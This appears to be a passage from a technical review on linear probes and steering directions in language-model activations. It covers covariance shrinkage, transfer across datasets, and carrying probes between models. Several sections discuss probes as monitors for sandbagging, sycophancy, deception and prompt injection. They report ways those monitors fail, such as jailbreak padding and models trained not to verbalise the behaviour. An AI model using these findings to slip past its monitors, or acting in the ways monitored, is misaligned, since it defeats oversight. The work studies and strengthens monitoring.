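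They compared 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they compared the probabilities of positive and negative words. Stronger steering also affects unrelated behavior more, so they compared directions at strengths that had equal effects on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

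In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference.

In the two-feature example, the covariance matrix is exact, so any ridge term lowers the AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate a covariance matrix over several thousand coordinates from about 2,900 answers or 1,000 reviews, so a substantial ridge term helped.

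They then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they identified the range of directions within one standard error of the best for steering, and did the same for detection. The steering range lay closer to the mean difference than the detection range in 59 of the 60. Their rule allows the two ranges to overlap, but in 55 cases they did not.

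The exact direction that steers best is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. This advantage disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for the probe and for steering, but detection and steering still worked best with different directions in all six combinations.

### Filters and patterns

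In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained why weights that detect a signal well in brain recordings can describe it poorly. A filter is a set of weights that reads a signal from data, whereas a pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. According to *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, a large weight on one recording channel doesn't necessarily mean that the channel resembles the signal. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula a = Σw, which converts a filter w into its pattern a by multiplying it by the data's covariance matrix Σ.

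In the first section's example, the discriminant was (1, −0.9), which subtracts x₂ only to cancel noise in x₁. Adding this filter to an activation would also lower x₂, which has nothing to do with the concept. Multiplying the filter by the within-class covariance gives its pattern, (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show that the discriminant's pattern is always proportional to the mean difference.

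This suggests that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. If so, a push along the discriminant in the two-feature example would have 47% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference, even though the discriminant is a much better detector.

Sadeghi and Becker used this idea, together with the measured side effects, to predict the steering results. Their predictions were right about the best steering range in all six combinations but less accurate about the strength of the effect. For truthfulness at λ = τ, they predicted 38% of the mean difference's effect for Llama and 33% for Gemma, but measured 21% and 64%, so other components of the push also affect the results.

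For some concepts, the direction that works best for a probe also works well for steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward "unknown" on factual questions. This raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. In two of the three models, steering along the best probe direction increased abstention about as much as steering along the mean difference.

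### How much the covariance estimate matters

Mohammad and Bayazıt's harm detector uses a linear discriminant direction at every layer and measures the cosine between it and the activation at the last token of the request. A small neural network then classifies the request from seven numbers that describe how the cosine changes through the layers. The table gives the detector's F1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful requests caught.

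| Covariance estimate | F1, all training data | F1, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance, inverted directly | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal (variances only) | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge term | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 79.6 |

The Ledoit–Wolf method used here is an older, linear version of the shrinkage that Holstege and colleagues used. It replaces the covariance matrix with (1 − α)Σ_W + ατI and calculates α from the data. This gives the same direction as a ridge term of λ = ατ/(1 − α), so using the method amounts to selecting one member of Sadeghi and Becker's family. For example, α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = τ.

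Inverting the sample covariance without shrinkage ruins the detector. But the mean difference, which needs no covariance matrix, scored 85.8, half a point below the best result and above the diagonal estimate. The choice of direction may matter less here because the detector combines information from all the layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage especially for small samples, but the fixed ridge term did better with 100 examples.

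Across eight benchmarks, the Llama detector had an average F1 of 86.3, compared with 87.8 for the best of four separate safety classifiers. Appending 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, lowered the detector's F1 from 86.3 to 81.5.

Covariance made a larger difference for Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read prewritten answers, some factual and some hallucinated, from three datasets. These are the average AUROCs:

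| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |
| The same logistic regression after ZCA whitening | 0.790 |

Whitening made logistic regression worse than the plain mean difference. Lee and colleagues attribute this to amplified noise in low-variance directions, which is likely given their sample sizes. On one dataset, each probe had about 4,700 training examples for Llama's 4,096 coordinates. The random matrix formula predicts that whitening with so few examples would stretch some directions of already white data about 16-fold. On TruthfulQA, the probes had fewer training examples than coordinates. Waterbirds, where whitening helped, had more than twice as many training images as features.

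The paper's title overstates the role of the mean difference. Lee and colleagues found that removing this direction from the activations reduced detection to chance, and they take this as evidence that the direction dominates the signal. But removing it makes the two class averages equal, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use, regardless of the geometry. The same would happen in the two-feature example, even though the mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.67 there, compared with 0.93 for the discriminant.

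### Linear and nonlinear probes

Lee and colleagues found that the discriminant with shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. The mean difference and logistic regression are both linear probes, so 73% is the share of the linear signal between them that depends on covariance. To test for a nonlinear signal, they trained a small neural network on the same activations. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that neural-network probes classified true and false statements less accurately than logistic regression.

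Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to detect whether that word correctly described the answer. They paired both correct and incorrect answers with each word equally often, so neither the answer's length or style nor the appended word could predict the label on its own.

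| Model | Linear discriminant | Neural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.10 |

Poor covariance estimates can't explain these gaps. Bhandari and colleagues had between 280 and 600 training examples per coordinate, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula gave a shrinkage α below 0.0001. Tuning α on validation data changed the AUROC by at most 0.01. With only 20,000 examples, the discriminant's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.05 lower for Llama and Qwen, so too little data can explain part of an apparent advantage for neural networks.

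Correlations between coordinates mattered, though. Shrinking the covariance matrix until only the variances remained lowered the discriminant's validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

The labels may explain much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Suppose a model represents an answer's correctness as 1 or −1 on one axis and the appended word as 1 or −1 on another. The matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the mismatched cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero and no linear probe can separate them. A neural network can separate them by, in effect, multiplying the coordinates. The discriminant did better than chance, so the models must also represent the match itself to some extent.

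The neural network could combine the appended word with an answer's length in the same way. If correct answers tend to be shorter, "short and True" predicts a match, even though neither part does so alone. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may perform this kind of operation and are still vulnerable to such confounders. Their results show that a nonlinear probe can predict the label better, but not that the models represent truth nonlinearly. The models were also smaller than Lee and colleagues', and other research suggests that true and false statements are easier to separate linearly in larger models.

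### Transfer to new datasets

A monitor has to work on conversations that differ from its training data. Bhandari and colleagues tested their trivia probes, without retraining, on two other question sets, HaluEval (a hallucination benchmark) and PopQA (which has many questions about obscure people and things).

| Model | Test data | Mean difference | Linear discriminant | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
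| Gemma | HaluEval | 0.616 | 0.703 | 0.745 |
| Gemma | PopQA | Not significant | 0.558 | 0.653 |
| Llama | HaluEval | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.589 | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Qwen | HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.678 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 0.672 | 0.595 | 0.573 |

The plain mean difference performed best only for Qwen on PopQA, where the most flexible probe did worst. It also outperformed the discriminant for Qwen on HaluEval. The mean difference can outperform the discriminant when correlations change in the new data, as in the first section's example. *The Geometry of Truth* also reports that the mean difference identifies truth directions better than other linear probes.

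But a developer couldn't have predicted this win from the training data, because the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.541 on held-out trivia questions. The comparison is also unusual because the models often responded to PopQA questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic grading counted as incorrect. A probe could therefore score well by detecting requests for clarification.

The mean difference between activations for true and false answers can also change direction from one dataset to another. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mean differences from separate datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. They also ran a small test on 817 answers written by a Qwen model. A probe for prewritten answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the mean difference from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than chance. A covariance matrix estimated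 from the training data can't be used to predict the direction of the difference in new data.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for directions that do transfer. They trained logistic regression on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses in role-playing scenarios, some of them deceptive. It reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

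Next they restricted the probe to a few eigenvectors of the training data's covariance matrix. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 most improved the result on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 eigenvectors, this raised the AUROC to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging. So the information was present, but the original probe had combined it with features that didn't transfer.

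Choosing the same number of eigenvectors by highest variance did far worse on the two harder datasets, as did choosing those the original probe weighted most. Whitening and shrinkage adjust each direction according to its variance, so neither can reliably pick out the directions that transfer.

Selecting eigenvectors this way requires labels from the new dataset, which a developer may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest scores along each eigenvector and rate how well the contrast between them would generalize. Keeping the 19 top-rated eigenvectors raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

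### Confounded labels and textual evidence

A covariance adjustment makes a probe better at predicting whatever labels it is trained on. If correct answers in the training data are usually shorter, length predicts the labels, and the adjusted probe will use it. Bhandari and colleagues compared their balanced labels with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels, using neural-network probes for both. The ordinary labels gave higher AUROCs on trivia questions for two of the three models, but the balanced labels did better in five of the six transfer tests. This is consistent with the probes trained on ordinary labels having learned shortcuts, but those probes also used activations from a different token, which may explain part of the difference.

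Adjusting for covariance can make a probe more dependent on a shortcut. Suppose the second feature in the two-feature example only records whether a text contains a telltale phrase. This feature has little noise, so the discriminant gives it almost all the weight. Removing the phrase from the test texts eliminates the difference between the classes on that feature. The discriminant's AUROC then falls from 0.93 to 0.53, while the mean difference's falls only from 0.67 to 0.64.

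Probes for language models rely on text that openly reveals a behaviour, for instance in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias, and found that filtering out those tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes on these models scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

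*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. Scores below 0.10 mean the probes nearly always ranked harmless requests above malicious ones, so the remaining cues must have misled them. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on particular words, but it doesn't show how well they could detect malicious requests without those words.

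Explicit evidence also limits what any probe can achieve when few texts contain it. Hai and Li analyse probes for demographic bias, assuming that a fraction α of texts (not the shrinkage weight above) contain a marker such as "he" or "she" and that the rest contain no information about the label. The highest possible AUROC is then

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where s is the distance between the two marked groups after whitening. If every text has a marker and s is large, the AUROC is close to 1. If only 30% of texts have one, it can't exceed 0.755, even when the probe recognizes every marker perfectly. The limit applies to nonlinear probes as well. Standard bias tests put a marker in every text, so a near-perfect score on them reveals little about how the probe will do on ordinary text.

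## Moving a probe from one model to another

A probe is a list of weights for one model's activations, so it stops working when a developer replaces the model. The new model may have a different number of coordinates, and even if it doesn't, its coordinates represent different things. When Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes unchanged between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same width and depth, the probes performed at chance (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

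The obvious solution is to fit a new probe to the second model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) note that this takes little compute and consider it usually preferable if the labelled texts are still available. But a company may have deleted those texts, or they may belong to another company that can't share them. The alternative is to run both models on the same unlabelled texts, called anchors, and find a map between their activations. The map can preserve the variances, shrink some directions or whiten the data, and this choice affects how well the probe works afterwards.

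### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is a rotation, which one finds by a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let the rows of X_A and X_B be the old and new models' activations for the same texts, after subtracting each model's mean:

1. Compute X_BᵀX_A, which contains the covariances between the two models' coordinates, apart from a constant factor.
2. Find its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ.
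3. Set R = UVᵀ. This sets the nonzero singular values to 1, as Muon does with weight updates.

R is the rotation that brings the old model's activations closest to the new model's, and it turns a probe w into Rw. For example, if the new activations are the old ones rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁), the probe (1, −0.9) becomes (0.9, 1) and gives the same scores as before. With 600 anchors, R covers at most 599 directions and drops any part of the probe outside them.

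A rotation is a natural choice when two models differ only in their random starting weights. McCann (2026) found that such transformers, with up to 70 million parameters, compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of them reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant guess would, until a Procrustes rotation aligned the two models' activations.

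Ridge regression is more flexible. It predicts the old model's activations from the new model's, h_A ≈ Mh_B + b, with a penalty on the squared entries of M. The old probe's score is then wᵀMh_B plus a constant, so the probe for the new model is Mᵀw. A rotation gives the same probe whichever direction it is fitted in, but the regression has to run from the new model to the old one, even though the probe moves from old to new. Sadeghi and Becker tested both directions. When the new model was Gemma, probes kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance with the right direction and at most 17% with the wrong one.

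A whitened rotation whitens both models' activations, rotates one set onto the other, then undoes the whitening. Unlike a plain rotation, it can correct for differences in variance between the models, but it has to invert covariance matrices estimated from the anchors.

### How much a rotated probe keeps

Alpman and Altun tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. They fitted each rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and moved mean-difference probes without labels from the new model.

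Three of the four core tasks depend only on the input: detecting harmful requests (hh-rlhf), distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones (XSTest), and distinguishing hard mathematics problems from easy ones (MATH-500). On these, the rotated probes achieved 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a mean-difference probe fitted on the new model. On TruthfulQA they achieved 86%, or 74% when compared with logistic regression fitted on the new model.

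These percentages overstate the method's value, because a new probe needs few labelled examples to match the rotated one. It needed at most 4 on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500. Averaging probes from several model families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap on every core task except hh-rlhf, where there was almost no gap.

Sycophancy was harder because the label depends on whether the new model changes its answer to agree with the user. The mean difference's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and logistic regression's from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because models are sycophantic on different prompts, so even a perfect translation would predict the old model's behaviour, not the new one's. Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the mean difference's loss to this disagreement, but 98% on a subset of prompts where the models agreed less often, so the share is very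 uncertain.

### Why maps that fit better carry probes worse

Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with five more flexible maps. The table shows the results with 600 anchors, averaged over the four core tasks. Fit is the cosine between predicted and actual activations on held-out sentences. The last column compares the translated probe with the new model's own mean difference.

| Map | Fit | Transferred AUROC | Cosine with the new model's own probe |
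|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.598 | 0.880 | 0.284 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.640 | 0.796 | 0.045 |
| Ridge regression | 0.715 | 0.848 | 0.123 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.665 | 0.860 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.671 | 0.797 | 0.063 |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 0.719 | 0.840 | 0.139 |

All the alternatives fitted the sentences better than the rotation did, but probes moved with them worked less well. This was still true for ridge regression and the nonlinear maps when the data was increased to 20,000 sentences. Their fit rose to between 0.76 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the rotation, but the probes' AUROCs were 0.852 to 0.877, compared with 0.891 with the rotation.

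This is because fit mostly measures high-variance directions. The highest-variance quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance in the SQuAD sentences, but the other three quarters held 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's. Ridge regression can shrink those directions with little loss of fit. It kept 88% of the signal in the highest-variance quarter and 12% in the lowest. A rotation treats all the directions it covers equally.

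This distortion occurs even if one model is an exact rotation of the other, in which case a plain rotation would transfer the probe perfectly. In the two-feature example, a ridge penalty of 0.1 turns the mean-difference probe (1, 0) into (0.725, 0.225) in the old model's coordinates, and its AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.71.

The cosines in the table make the transferred probes look worse than they are, because a probe can point in a quite different direction and still work. On MATH-500, rotated probes had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the new model's own probes but kept about 95% of their above-chance AUROC. A more direct measure of how well a probe works is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread within a class. With 20,000 sentences, this was 2.17 for the rotation and 1.78 to 2.03 for the other maps, so the maps differed much less on this measure than in cosine.

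Shrinkage explains the whitened rotation's poor result less well. If one model were an exact rotation of the other and the covariances were known, whitening would cancel out and the probe would transfer perfectly. The small number of anchors is a more likely cause. The models have 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates, so with 600 sentences at least 1,961 directions had no variance in the sample, and the ridge term alone determined how far whitening stretched them. When Alpman and Altun chose the ridge term by five-fold cross-validation in another run, the whitened rotation's AUROC was 0.85 instead of 0.80. They report no results for it with 20,000 sentences, so their experiments are evidence only against whitening with few anchors.

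### Shrinking the probe's covariance

The probe can also be more or less covariance-adjusted. Alpman and Altun varied this by increasing γ, the weight that shrinkage gives to an isotropic covariance, which moves the probe from the linear discriminant to the mean difference at γ = 1. Sadeghi and Becker had done the same within single models. The table shows the AUROC after a plain rotation for the first 12 pairs Alpman and Altun tested, with the AUROC of the same kind of probe fitted on the new model in brackets.

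| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 (0.965) | 0.964 (0.974) | 0.973 (0.980) | 0.978 (0.980) |
| XSTest | 0.866 (0.916) | 0.898 (0.937) | 0.930 (0.957) | 0.970 (0.976) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 (0.853) | 0.739 (0.929) | 0.813 (0.931) | 0.824 (0.873) |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 (0.736) | 0.614 (0.750) | 0.669 (0.778) | 0.776 (0.787) |

Shifting the probe's direction toward the mean difference raised the transferred AUROC on all four tasks. On TruthfulQA, the last step raised the transferred AUROC from 0.81 to 0.82 but lowered the native AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87, so a developer who tuned γ on the old model would stop too early. In 18 model pairs added later, the rise was less regular on two tasks, but the mean difference still transferred best on all four.

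Tuning on the old model selects too little regularization because any direction that predicts the labels there improves the score, even if the new model has no matching direction. In all 30 pairs, low-variance directions matched much less well between models than high-variance ones. Low-variance directions are also poorly estimated. With γ = 0.3, probes fitted on two halves of the same training data had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for mean differences.

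Training a probe on more data can make transfer worse. On TruthfulQA with γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the training set from 30 to 300 examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 and lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The larger set let the probe make better use of directions specific to the old model.

Logistic regression, with its penalty tuned on the old model, had the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.91 on XSTest, compared with 0.97 for the mean difference, and 0.70 on MATH-500, compared with 0.78. But part of the XSTest gap appears even without changing models. The probes for that task were trained on a different dataset of harmful requests, and with more training examples, tuning chose a weaker penalty that lowered logistic regression's AUROC on XSTest from 0.98 to 0.96.

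Logistic regression can work better than the mean difference. On a separate test of detecting prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model), rotated logistic regression probes had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.781 for mean differences.

### When the mean difference doesn't transfer

Sadeghi and Becker moved covariance-adjusted probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models, using ridge maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC, but this makes the loss look small because AUROC changes little near its maximum. They kept 65% to 79% of the gap between the classes, measured relative to the classes' spread.

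They also tried rotations, which did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The other two both involved moving sentiment probes into Gemma, where rotations kept 57% and 76% while ridge regression kept 86% and 91%. So the advantage rotations had in Alpman and Altun's experiments doesn't hold for every model and probe.

The mean difference does not have an advantage in every study. In the Gemma 3 model that Sadeghi and Becker used, it was already a poor probe, with AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.63, and it reached only 0.52 to 0.58 after being moved to another model. It worked well in the Gemma 4 models that Alpman and Altun used, but they also used deeper layers and each model's chat format, either of which could have contributed to the better results. A developer should at least check that the mean difference works on the old model before moving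 it.

Steering directions transferred less reliably than probes. The translated mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the new model's own mean difference, and it kept a smaller share than the probe did in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Smaller models may have less in common. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a forum post, reports that a probe for sports news was 97% accurate when moved between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained on the target model. Between a Gemma and a Qwen model with about 2 billion parameters each, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity and about chance for sentiment. The author tested such probes on no other pair from different families.

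### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Each model's activation x is replaced by a list of its similarities to the same m anchors,

(s(x, a₁), …, s(x, aₘ)),

and the developer trains the probe on this list. The list has m entries whatever the model's width, so the same probe can read any model's list.

The usual similarity is the cosine, which rotations and changes of scale don't affect. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the inner product after whitening, (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ). Like the whitened cosine, this inner product isn't affected by invertible linear transformations, but the paper shrinks Σ by 15% for stability, so its invariance is only approximate.

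They also learned the anchors as weighted averages of many examples, which reduces noise. With both changes, they matched 82% to 96% of test sentences between small language models, compared with 0.3% to 10% using cosines and random anchors. But in an image-classification test, whitening alone, with random anchors, often gave lower accuracy than the cosine.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector and measure its angle to each of 300 or 600 anchors, so they don't have to decide which layers of two models correspond. On average, transferred probes kept 91% of above-chance AUROC for predicting the correct answers to trivia questions, 85% for detecting unsafe responses and 88% for predicting whether a mathematics solution would be correct.

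Some probes failed when moved, which the averages don't show. On two-choice TruthfulQA questions, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, mainly because every probe moved to one small Llama model performed near chance. For mathematics, probes moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.52, although probes trained on that model reached 0.79. In both cases, the new model's activations contained the information, but the probe from the original model couldn't detect it.

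Alpman and Altun compared relative representations with rotations on their four core tasks. With logistic regression for both, relative representations had an AUROC of 0.71 and rotations had 0.82. The comparison may be unfair to relative representations, because both methods used SQuAD sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos take their anchors from the task's own training data.

The choice of anchors affects rotations too. Using unlabelled texts from each task's own domain raised the rotations' average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90. For detecting prompt injections, replacing the 600 SQuAD sentences with 600 texts from a mix of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the mean difference's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89, more than using 5,000 SQuAD sentences did.
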